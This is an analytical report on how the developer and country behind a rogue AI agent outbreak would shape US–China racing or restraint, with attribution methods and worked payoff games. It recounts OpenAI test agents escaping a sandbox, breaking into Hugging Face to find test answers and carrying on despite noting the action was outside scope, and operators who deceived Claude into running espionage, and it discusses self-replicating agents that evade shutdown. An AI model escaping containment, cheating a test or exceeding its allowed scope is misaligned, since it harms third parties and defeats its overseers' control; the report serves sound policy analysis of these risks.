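# How the source of an outbreak's model shapes racing versus restraint between the United States and China

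## Rogue agents, kinds of model and what racing and restraint mean

AI agents are programs in which a language model chooses the next step of a task and carries it out, by writing code, logging in to services or sending messages, with little human input. Some researchers and officials fear that agents could escape the control of the people who built and launched them, copy themselves from computer to computer and keep running. American and Chinese companies train most of the strongest models, and the two governments see each other as rivals in AI. If agents did spread this way, each government would have to decide whether to push harder for the lead or accept limits on its own companies. That decision may depend partly on whose model the agents run on.

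In an invented case, a hospital group in Ohio, a shipping firm in Rotterdam and a university in Guangzhou all find unfamiliar programs on their servers one week in spring. The programs are AI agents that break into badly defended machines, rent more computing capacity with stolen payment details and install copies of themselves wherever they get in. Nobody sends a ransom demand, and nobody seems to be giving the agents orders. By Friday they are running on tens of thousands of machines in sixty countries, and investigators agree on which model they use.

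Suppose the rogue agents run on an American company's best model, which the company sells as an online service and has never published. The US government would first call the company, which may be able to cut the agents off within the hour. Officials would then want proof that the next model is safe before anyone launches it, but this would conflict with their wish to avoid serious damage to the firms that give the United States its lead. The Chinese government could blame an American company, but it would also have reason to wonder whether China's own developers, who are working towards the same abilities, are about to have the same accident.

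If the American company has instead published the model for anyone to download, Washington still asks the company to shut it down, but the company can't. Officials come under pressure to stop such releases, and developers reply that users would switch to Chinese models. Beijing can call the release reckless, though Chinese firms may well be running the same model.

If the model's developer is Chinese rather than American, the machines, agents and damage are the same, but Washington has a foreign developer to blame. It could ban the model or tighten controls on chip exports, neither of which would make much sense if the developer were American. Beijing would want to point out that anyone, anywhere, could have launched the agents. It might also quietly tighten its rules on what Chinese developers may publish.

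All of this is guesswork about what governments would want, since nobody has watched them in such a crisis.

### What counts as an outbreak

A rogue agent is an AI system that takes actions in the world which neither its developer nor its operator (whoever runs it) intended or can readily stop. Much alarming AI activity falls outside this definition because the operator intended it. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy and defence contractor Booz Allen, describes how Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, reported an espionage campaign in autumn 2025 that AI conducted almost entirely by itself. Those agents were autonomous but not rogue, because the spies wanted them to act that way.

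An outbreak is rogue agents running and spreading on many computers outside their developer's control. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar scenario, "rogue replication", in which a few agents learn to copy themselves, secure computing power and evade shutdown. The resulting population keeps running after its original task ends, and no party can enforce a stop. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reserve "loss of control" for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An outbreak need not be that severe, and one that the developer can end within hours still counts.

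The AI incidents of 2026 were contained breaches, not outbreaks. In the best-known incident, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, the site where developers share models. Across these incidents, agents did things nobody had asked for on networks where they did not belong, but they left no self-sustaining population behind. Any claim about how the US and Chinese governments would handle an outbreak must therefore be inferred from smaller events.

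The source of an outbreak is the developer and country that trained the model the agents run on, even if other people modified, launched or hosted it. If a hobbyist in Brazil strips the safeguards from a Chinese model and a criminal in Romania runs the result on rented servers in Virginia, the source is still Chinese. Such chains are common. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes downloadable models as the product of many stages of modification and redistribution, often across several jurisdictions.

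### Who can switch off what

A model's weights are the numbers that store what it has learned and determine its behaviour. Training a model is very expensive, but the resulting weights are a file that is easy to copy.

A closed model runs only on servers that its developer controls or authorises. An agent built on one uses a small program on the invaded machine to click and type, and for each decision this program sends a request to those servers and waits for the answer. When such an agent "copies itself", it copies only the small program. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines full self-replication as moving the weights, the application code and the software that runs them onto another machine without human supervision. An agent built on a closed model can't do this unless it or somebody else breaks in and steals the weights.

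When rogue agents run on a closed model, its developer can block the accounts they use. If the agents use stolen accounts and the developer cannot tell them from paying customers, it can withdraw the model from everyone and accept the losses. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists control over access and the power to withdraw a model among the options that closed developers have and that open release permanently removes.

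The switch can fail in two ways. First, agents that lose access to one model might carry on with a downloaded one, because they keep their instructions and notes as ordinary text that another model can read. The source would then change in the middle of the outbreak. Second, thieves might copy a closed model's weights. The stolen copy would run on any sufficiently powerful computer without the developer's permission, as an open model does. If an outbreak on a closed model lasted for weeks, one of these failures would almost certainly have happened. If it was theft, the developer would face questions about its security as well as about the model's conduct.

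An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, copy, alter and run. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says such a model comes with "no undo button". The developer can publish a corrected version, but existing copies stay unchanged unless their owners replace them. Licence terms do little to control how those copies are used. The paper cites allegations that Chinese military users adopted models from the American company Meta, whose licence forbade this.

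Once the weights are loose, the power to stop the agents passes to whoever controls the machines they run on. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes escalating measures against a system that resists, from monitoring and isolating particular machines, through splitting networks and denying computing power, to shutting down electricity supplies and accepting catastrophic side effects. He notes that dormant copies may survive on scattered devices and could restart the outbreak if officials restore service before clearing them. To act against computers in another country, a government must either win that state's cooperation or violate its sovereignty, a problem Gruetzemacher notes but leaves aside.

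| Model | What its developer can do | What Washington can do | What Beijing can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed American frontier model, weights secure | Block accounts, or withdraw the model everywhere | Press the developer to act | Block the service and clear machines in China; for the rest, rely on an American company |
| American open-weight model | Share what it knows; publish fixes that others may ignore | Call on the developer's knowledge; clear machines in the United States | Study the weights; clear machines in China |
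| Chinese open-weight model | Share what it knows; publish fixes that others may ignore | Study the weights; clear machines in the United States; ask Beijing for the developer's help | Call on the developer's knowledge; clear machines in China |

The nationality of an open-weight model determines which government can summon the engineers who trained it, but it doesn't let either government shut the model down. The technical position is nearly the same for an American and a Chinese open-weight outbreak, so if Washington reacts to them very differently, the reason is likely to be political. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest on similar grounds, since released weights cross borders and cannot be recalled.

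The largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise to run, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Rogue agents using them would therefore have to run mostly in data centres and on corporate servers, where authorities can at least look for them. This practical constraint weakens with time. *Open-weight models*, a collection of measurements by the American research group Epoch AI, reported in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best models from no more than a year earlier.

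Tse and colleagues also raise a doubt about the whole comparison. Their framework was produced jointly by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. It deliberately leaves out loss of control because, they argue, no substantial evidence shows that open release makes it worse. Z.AI has an obvious interest in that conclusion. The conclusion may well be right about how likely agents are to go rogue, since a closed model can misbehave just as an open one can, but it does not address who can end an outbreak. Tse and colleagues write that if a published model later proves unacceptably dangerous, the response has to come from everyone else who hosts or uses it, because nobody can reverse the release.

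### Racing, restraint and acts that are both

Racing means speeding up AI development, or weakening a rival's, to gain or keep a lead. A government races when it pays for more computing power, waives a safety test so a model ships sooner, denies a rival advanced chips or bans a rival's models from its market. Hindering distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers, can also be racing. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (roughly, "After two quiet months for Chinese models, has Kimi K3.1 Pro saved face?"), the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) lists action by three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, among the recent pressures on Chinese developers over distillation.

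Restraint means accepting limits on one's own development, release or use of AI, such as restrictions on release, mandatory tests or pauses in training. Companies as well as governments can practise it. Tse and colleagues recount that Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, first to vetted security partners in controlled settings, then more widely through an online service, and published the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. The White House set up a voluntary review of certain closed frontier models for cyber risk, which reportedly did not extend to open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. This review is a mild form of restraint, and it applies to models that their developers can already shut off.

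Racing and restraint can both influence a single decision. In June 2026 the Trump administration was still debating how to release Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, given safety and security worries, when the Chinese model GLM-5.2 appeared and drew praise for matching a recent Claude model at agent work. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos supposed that Chinese military hackers were laughing at Americans who kept cutting each other off. A security researcher told Axios that restricting American models could leave defenders less able to anticipate what was coming. Both men saw China's progress as a reason to loosen a limit at home.

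Some acts are both racing and restraint. If Washington bans a Chinese open-weight model, it limits what Americans can use and also takes customers from the Chinese developer. Restraint is the main motive if officials would impose the same limit on an American model with the same fault. A ban on every open-weight model above some level of hacking ability is therefore mostly restraint, even if Chinese companies lose the most from it, while a ban on only Chinese companies' models is mostly racing if equally risky American models stay available.

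Public statements are a poor guide to racing and restraint. 佘 mocks the leading American companies for calling for brakes on frontier AI while releasing one flagship model after another. Booz Allen, which sells cyber services, took a year of AI-run intrusions, some of them by American models, as proof that the United States must "create and sustain cyber overmatch".

### Where the two countries' developers stand in late 2026

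American closed models lead, and the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are some months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight models with 337, a score a Claude model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

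These gaps change quickly. When Kimi K3.1 Pro first appeared in October, still without public weights, it scored 55 on another index, against 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that no model headed for open release had ever come so close. Only weeks before, according to 佘, the models on the top-ten lists had been almost all American. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they keep private, so the true American lead could be longer than the public one.

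For an outbreak, skill at breaking into computers matters more than a general score, and the gap in that skill looks wider. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models, before Moonshot had published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. AISI tested the earlier GLM-5.2 and found it four months behind on short hacking tasks and nearly seven months behind on long attacks through simulated networks, which more closely resemble what spreading agents would have to do. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks when it was released, but still well short of the strongest closed American models.

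The most dangerous agents anyone could build at the end of 2026 would run on a closed American model, and somebody would have to steal that model to keep them running against the developer's will. The most capable freely downloadable model is Chinese. If criminals or careless hobbyists choose the best free model their hardware can run, the model behind an outbreak is more likely to be Chinese, even if nobody in China was involved in launching it.

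## Finding out whose model is behind an outbreak

People might say an outbreak "came from China" because a Chinese company trained the model, somebody in China launched the agents, or the agents are running on Chinese computers. Each of these can be true without the others. Attribution means working out which model, operator and country an outbreak came from, and whether anybody intended it. Investigators may answer some of these questions weeks before the rest.

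### The layers behind "whose model?"

Suppose a Chinese company trains a model, partly by distillation from a closed American one, and publishes the weights. An Indian software firm fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further on the firm's own examples) to make it better at managing servers. A freelancer in Poland downloads the Indian version and launches it as an agent, with instructions to cut a client's computing bills. The agent cuts costs by using other people's computers without permission, and a month later thousands of copies of it are running on badly defended machines in Brazil.

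The source is Chinese, but an accurate headline could name any of the five countries. Chinese officials could argue that the agents got their skill at breaking into computers from the American model. The Indian firm may have trained away a habit of stopping when a task looks improper. The Polish freelancer gave the instruction, and Brazil has the machines, so it can turn them off.

Which layer matters most depends on what a government wants to do. To end the outbreak, officials need to know where the agents are running. To prosecute somebody, they need to know who launched them. To prevent a repeat, they need to know how the dangerous behaviour got into the model. With an open-weight model, they can test this by giving the original and the fine-tuned version the same task on an isolated network. If only the fine-tuned version starts taking over other machines, the original developer has a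 decent defence. But the test takes time, and politicians may decide whom to blame before the results arrive.

### What investigators can use

Locating the machines is usually the easy part. Investigators can use network addresses to trace an infected computer to the one that infected it, although the owner of that second computer is often another victim.

For a closed model, the best evidence is in the developer's logs, which can record the text of every request and answer, the time, the account and the means of payment. If police recover a long, unusual string of text from an infected machine and the developer finds the same string in its logs, the match is close to conclusive. It identifies the model more reliably than the person who used it, since criminals use stolen accounts. Only the developer can easily run this search, and a developer that expects blame has a reason to delay.

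When someone runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, the developer receives no requests to log and may not know that the copy exists. Many people instead use open-weight models through a hosting company, which may keep its own logs. Agents that carry their weights with them don't need a hosting company.

Such agents do leave their weights on the machines they invade, and investigators can compare a captured file with published models. If nobody has altered the weights, a checksum (a short code computed from a file's contents) will match exactly. If somebody has fine-tuned them, investigators can compare the weights directly, because fine-tuning usually shifts each one only slightly. One measure, cosine similarity, is 1 when two models' weights are proportional and near 0 when they are unrelated. A fine-tuned model typically scores close to 1 against its parent, while models trained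 separately from scratch score near 0 even if they share a design. Somebody who wants to hide a model's parentage can reorder its weights in ways that don't change its behaviour, and investigators must then undo the reordering before they compare.

Captured weights are the strongest evidence of whose model is behind an open-weight outbreak, but they don't identify who launched the agents. They are also little use for detecting distillation, because a model trained from scratch on another model's answers shares none of that model's weights.

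Investigators who don't have the weights can try fingerprinting, or identifying a model from patterns in its output. They put the same few hundred questions to the unknown model and to known ones, then compare the words each model uses most, the requests it refuses and its unusual mistakes. This is weaker evidence than the weights because fine-tuning changes the patterns and distillation copies them, so the Chinese model in the example might look partly American. A distilled model may even identify itself as the model it learned from.

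False matches become more likely as investigators test more candidate models. A test that wrongly matches one unrelated pair in fifty would produce about two false matches if investigators ran it against a hundred unrelated models. No comparison of weights or answers can identify a model that the investigators have no copy of.

Investigators can also study the agents' behaviour, including how skilled they are, what they look for and what they leave alone. This is better evidence of the agents' purpose than of who developed them, as the best-documented incident so far illustrates.

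### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off some of their safeguards and put the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. Agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, another American company, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the agents were its own. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) gave the first outline of the dates, based largely on unnamed people familiar with the investigation. The remaining details come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, and the technical report that OpenAI published in late August.

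| Date in July 2026 | Event | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Agents reach the public internet | OpenAI |
| About 9 | The agent tries to break out of its test environment | Reuters |
| 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | Reuters and OpenAI |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing which model was behind it | Hugging Face |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data | OpenAI |
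| 18 to 19 | OpenAI staff find clues in their logs that an agent had escaped | Reuters |
| 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate one of its hacking tests | OpenAI |
| 20 | The two companies compare evidence, and OpenAI connects its agents to the breach | OpenAI |
| 21 | OpenAI names its models publicly | OpenAI |

The accounts differ in small ways. Time zones may partly explain the disagreement over the escape date. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the summary of Hugging Face's later timeline, in which the recovered actions begin at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, still the evening of 8 July in California. Reuters also put the companies' first contact at about 20 July, while OpenAI dates its customer enquiry to the 17th. An OpenAI spokeswoman told Reuters that its report contained several inaccuracies but did not name any.

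On 16 July, Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events and had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but it could not identify the model. It suggested that this might have been either a hosted model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an open-weight model without safeguards. Both suggestions were wrong, because the agents came from a developer's internal test.

Hugging Face's co-founder Clement Delangue said afterwards that the agent's sophistication had made the company suspect a leading AI developer (Satter, 2026, *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*). The suspicion was correct, but sophistication alone would not have been enough to accuse anybody. Matt Suiche, an engineer at the security company Tolmo, told Satter that his firm's agents already achieved similar results without the latest models.

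The companies made the connection through ordinary investigation. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. The server name alone would have been ambiguous, since an attacker might have broken into OpenAI as well.

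Fingerprinting played no part in that identification and would probably have failed. OpenAI's technical report attributes most of the intrusion to an internal research model that the company never meant to release. Outsiders had no copy of that model to compare with the agents, so even the best methods could not have matched them.

OpenAI had the logs throughout, but it did not connect the intrusion to its own agents until about a week after Hugging Face had contained it. In late May, an internal team had seen agents getting forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to one of the hacking tests, but on-call staff decided they did not need to stop it. People familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company runs many evaluations at once and that staff sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. A closed model's developer can cut off rogue agents, but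 only after it notices that they are its own.

Identifying the exact models took longer still. OpenAI's first statement named GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released to the public, and an unnamed "pre-release model". A week later the company described the second model as an internal prototype. In August, OpenAI's summary *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explained that the prototype drove the main attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol agents reproduced part of it. The technical report adds that on 19 July agents running on another internal model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain access inside OpenAI. OpenAI had developed all of these models, so the source was not in doubt after 20 July. If agents from an American and a Chinese developer shared their discoveries in this way, the outbreak would have no single source.

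The companies also had to establish whether anybody had intended the attack, and the agents' behaviour helped. In the timeline that Schneier reproduces, Hugging Face reports that the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets apparently linked to hacking tests, and it infers that they were trying to cheat. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who noticed that the agent had sent every destructive command to the cloud service in a mode that only simulates the result. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported on the day of the announcement that Delangue said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

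OpenAI could go further because it had stored the agents' written reasoning. In one passage, an agent noted that it was attacking a third party, "potentially outside intended scope", and continued because of its goal. Two American companies on good terms could settle the matter with this kind of record. But a Chinese ministry that got the record from an American company, or an American agency that got it from a Chinese company, would have to decide whether to believe it.

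### Why the victim turned to a Chinese model

To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face had to sort through thousands of commands, many of them disguised. It first tried American models that their developers offer as online services, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face had to submit real attack commands, and the services' safety filters blocked much of this work because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passes cybersecurity questions to an older model and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has protections designed to block cyber work.

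Hugging Face switched to Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the attack data and stolen credentials inside the company. With GLM-5.2 and other open-weight models, the team deciphered most of the material the agents had encrypted.

Some of the best evidence came from a machine outside both companies. The agents had used it as a base, and Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from it while fighting off the intrusion. The machine belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs, whose technology chief confirmed the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). Modal's own platform was intact. A headline could accurately have traced the attack to OpenAI, whose agents carried it out, or to Modal's customer, whose machine they used.

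Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, sees the episode as a reason not to judge whether a model is safe by its nationality. He argues that a ban on Chinese models would have stopped an American company from defending itself against an American model. OpenAI responded by admitting Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders wider access to its models. That fixes the problem for organisations that join before an attack begins.

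If the suspected model had been Chinese, American officials might have wondered whether GLM-5.2, which is also Chinese, had missed or misread evidence pointing to China. Because GLM-5.2 runs locally and the logs are ordinary files, investigators could repeat the analysis with other models and check the important findings by hand, but this would add to the delay.

### Two spying campaigns that did have operators

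In two cases from 2025, people deliberately used AI models from another country. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is Anthropic's own account of the first, an espionage campaign that used its model Claude. According to a summary by the American law firm Paul, Weiss, the operators persuaded Claude that it was helping a security firm with defensive tests, and Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation itself. The roughly 30 targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

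SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. Because Claude is a closed model, Anthropic could study the operation through its own records and disrupt it. Outsiders can't see those records and must largely rely on the company's account.

The second case is LAMEHUG, malware that CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, described in *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025). The Hacker News (2025) reported that the team learned on 10 July 2025 of emails that impersonated ministry officials and carried the program in an attachment. When someone opened the attachment, LAMEHUG used a language model to write short Windows commands for collecting documents and information about the computer. It then ran the commands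 and sent the results to the attackers.

The language model was Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud. LAMEHUG queried it through Hugging Face's online service, according to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods, and did not carry the weights itself. So if the attribution is right, Russian hackers attacked Ukrainian officials with a Chinese model that they reached through an American company. Investigators could identify the model without fingerprinting, because the malware had to specify which model to use. Because the attackers used a hosted copy, an American company could in principle have had logs of their requests, even though the weights were open.

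The Ukrainian team CERT-UA was more certain about which model LAMEHUG used than about who was using it. It linked the malware to APT28, a hacking group that works for the Russian state. *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that CERT-UA had only moderate confidence in this link and did not publish its reasons.

Blame fell on the operator in both cases. SecureWorld's headline refers to "China-Linked Hackers" and Mishcon de Reya's calls the malware Russian, and neither names the model's country of origin. This makes sense because the models were tools that did what the operators wanted. But the accusers also had reasons not to focus on the model. Anthropic would naturally want readers to think about the hackers, and Ukraine was at war with Russia but had no comparable quarrel with Alibaba. The cases would be stronger evidence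 that blame falls on the operator if an accuser had been on good terms with the operator's country and hostile to the model's.

### When there is no operator to blame

The person who launched the agents in an outbreak may be a hobbyist who made a mistake, or investigators may never find them. The Hugging Face breach doesn't show who would be blamed in either case, because OpenAI both trained and ran the models. Schneier, a security expert, asks readers to imagine that the same attack had come from a Chinese company's model, and writes, "This would be an international crisis." He is probably right, but his example changes the operator's country as well as the model's. A runaway test in a Beijing laboratory would look very different from an accident caused by a student in Texas who downloaded and launched a Chinese model, and with open-weight models the second kind of accident could happen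 anywhere.

The order in which investigators identify the model and the launcher may matter a great deal. With a closed model, they can use the developer's logs to identify the model and the account that launched the agents, both at about the same time. With an open-weight model, they might match captured weights to a published model within days but need months to find the launcher, if they ever do. During those months, only the developer and its country would be known, so governments and the press might blame them for the outbreak. This is an inference, and it could be wrong if officials learned to treat open-weight models as they treat ordinary hacking tools, whose authors' nationality rarely matters much.

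Governments may refuse to believe that nobody is in charge. Agents with no operator look much like agents whose operator is hiding. To tell them apart, investigators would want the agents' starting instructions, their notes to one another and evidence of whether new orders were still arriving. If the agents run on a Chinese model, American officials might suspect Beijing of directing them. Chinese officials could answer that Russian hackers have already used a Chinese model, and that anyone who wanted to frame China would choose one. If the agents ran on Claude and the American government faced the same suspicion, it could cite GTG-1002, a foreign group that has used Claude.

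## How beliefs about the cause change the incentive to race

Governments that agree on the source of an outbreak can still disagree about why it happened. Some officials will favour a maker-specific explanation, that it happened because of who built the model. They might blame a careless company, or a political system that rewards haste. Others will favour a shared-cause explanation, that the fault lies in the technology, so any developer could cause the next outbreak. The explanation each government accepts affects whether it still expects to gain by racing.

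### A game with invented numbers

A simple game can illustrate this. The numbers are inventions that keep the arithmetic easy, and they measure nothing real.

The United States and China each choose once whether to race or restrain, without knowing what the other will choose. If both restrain, each scores 0. If only one races, it gains 4 from its lead and the other loses 8. If both race, neither gets ahead, and these gains and losses cancel.

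Each country that races also has some chance of causing a catastrophe that would lower each country's score by 100. If that chance is 2%, each country's expected loss is 2 when one country races and 4 when both do. The table below lists the American score first.

| Each chance 2% | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 0, 0 | −10, 2 |
| US races | 2, −10 | −4, −4 |

If China shows restraint, the United States scores 2 by racing and 0 by showing restraint. If China races, the United States scores −4 by racing and −10 by showing restraint. Racing is better for the United States in both cases, and the same is true for China. So both race and score −4, although each would have scored 0 if both had shown restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to show restraint wouldn't solve it, because each side would gain by breaking the promise.

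Now suppose an outbreak happens and both governments accept a shared-cause explanation. Each raises its estimate of the danger from 2% to 6%, both for its own developers and for its rival's.

| Each chance 6% | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 0, 0 | −14, −2 |
| US races | −2, −14 | −12, −12 |

A country no longer gains by racing against a restrained rival, since it scores −2 rather than 0. But a country that holds back while its rival races scores −14, which is worse than the −12 it would get by racing too. Each country now does best by copying the other, so joint restraint has become stable, but joint racing is also stable. This is an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each side needs good reason to believe the other will hold back before it does so itself.

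The greater the danger, the less confident Washington needs to be that Beijing will restrain. If the danger is 6%, restraint is 2 points better than racing if Beijing restrains and 2 points worse if Beijing races, so Washington should restrain if it thinks Beijing is more likely than not to do the same. At 5%, Washington would need to be more than 75% confident, while at 7%, 25% would be enough.

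### Why blaming the maker leaves the race in place

If its rival shows restraint, a country gains 4 by racing, so racing is worthwhile only if the country's own chance of causing a catastrophe is below 4%. If the rival races, the country avoids a loss of 8 by racing too, so the threshold rises to 8%.

The rival's chance of causing a catastrophe affects neither threshold. If Chinese developers are racing, they endanger Americans whether or not American developers race too. A government choosing between racing and restraint should therefore consider how dangerous its own developers are. Learning that the other country's developers are more dangerous than it thought doesn't change which choice is better.

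| Whose developers look more dangerous after the outbreak? | American chance | Chinese chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 2% | 2% | Both race |
| Only American | 6% | 2% | Both race |
| Only Chinese | 2% | 6% | Both race |
| Both | 6% | 6% | Both restrain if each trusts the other to; otherwise both race |
| Only American, after a worse outbreak | 9% | 2% | The US restrains and China races |
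| Both, after a worse outbreak | 9% | 9% | Both restrain |

If only China's estimate of its own danger rises to 6%, Beijing would restrain if Washington did too. But Washington still puts its own danger at 2%, so it races, and Beijing then does better by racing too. The same happens in reverse if only the American estimate rises to 6%. A country restrains alone only if it puts its own danger above 8%, and it gains little by doing so. With the American estimate at 9% and the Chinese estimate at 2%, Washington scores −10 by restraining and −11 by racing.

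Blaming the outbreak on the model's maker therefore leaves the incentive to race in place, while blaming a cause shared by developers in both countries can give both governments a reason to stop racing. For that to happen, both governments have to accept the shared cause and apply it to their own developers. The country whose model was not involved will probably be harder to persuade. After an outbreak on an American model, American officials can hardly avoid doubting American developers, but Chinese officials can assume that their own companies are more careful. American officials can make the same assumption about American companies after an outbreak on a Chinese model.

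Beliefs about the rival do matter if a government can also race by holding the rival back. Suppose both countries are racing and Washington finds a way to stop China. Washington then gains its lead of 4 and removes the danger from Chinese developers, so its score improves by 6 if that danger was 2% and by 10 if it was 6%. If Washington blames only Chinese developers, stopping China would leave it with a score of 2, better than the 0 it could get from any agreement. If it blames the technology, stopping China would leave it at −2, and an agreement would be better.

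Some strategists expect governments to take this option. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence, similar to nuclear deterrence, in which rivals sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance in AI. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China and finds that they sabotage each other, even though cooperation would produce the most economic growth. Root adds that cumulative dangers such as misuse and misalignment (AI pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) could create conditions for cooperation.

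### When more AI is also the defence

An outbreak would frighten governments, but it would also give them a new use for powerful AI. Such AI might find rogue agents, repair the weaknesses they exploit and predict what they will do next. Suppose a country that races gains 3 from this use, whatever its rival does, and both governments still put the danger at 6%.

| Each chance 6%, with a defensive gain of 3 | China restrains | China races |
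|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 0, 0 | −14, 1 |
| US races | 1, −14 | −9, −9 |

Racing is again better whatever the rival does, so the prisoner's dilemma returns. The thresholds have risen from 4% and 8% to 7% and 11%. At 6%, any defensive gain above 2 restores the dilemma. An outbreak that persuades both governments of a shared cause could therefore still leave them racing if it also persuades them that only better AI can protect them.

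This result depends on the defence requiring a race. If a country could get the same 3 points while restraining, the gain would be available under both choices and the thresholds would return to 4% and 8%. There is some reason to hope that it could. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that countries can gain a lasting advantage by withstanding AI accidents well, and that this depends less on how developers build models than on how people deploy them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States build up its resilience and countermeasures without trying to win the race or slow it. Hugging Face used a downloadable model that was months behind the best to investigate its own break-in in July. But defenders might need much stronger models against stronger agents, so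 part of the defensive gain may require work at the frontier.

A rival may also misread defensive work, because a model that finds weaknesses to repair them can also find them to attack. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explains how states that want only safety can frighten one another, because many of the things a state does to protect itself make others less secure. Jervis gives the example of the 1949 US Senate hearings on the NATO treaty, where Secretary of State Dean Acheson suggested that only a guilty nation would feel threatened by it. Officials who think this way will take the other side's alarm as proof of bad intentions. According to the paper's abstract, the problem eases when defence has the advantage over attack and when states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A rival may not be able to tell whether AI that hunts rogue agents is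 meant for defence or attack.

### What the published models add

Jervis had already compared the prisoner's dilemma with the stag hunt. In the stag hunt, hunters who cooperate catch a stag, the outcome they all prefer, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. A hunter may leave only because he fears that another will. Jervis argues that fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. In the worked game, each side fears losing 8 by being left behind. If it would lose only 5, restraint at a danger of 6% would be better whatever the rival did, and neither side would need assurance that the other would hold back.

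Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, apply similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace people at most tasks of economic or military importance. In this study for RAND, an American research organisation, two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to safety. The country that reaches AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If either country accelerates, both pay a shared cost c. A country that keeps to the baseline pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x of arriving first, which is below one half. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

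(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and in an assurance game if the inequality runs the other way. For example, if A is 20, B is 4 and x is one quarter, acceleration against a cautious rival is worth 4, so the game changes when the shared cost passes 4.

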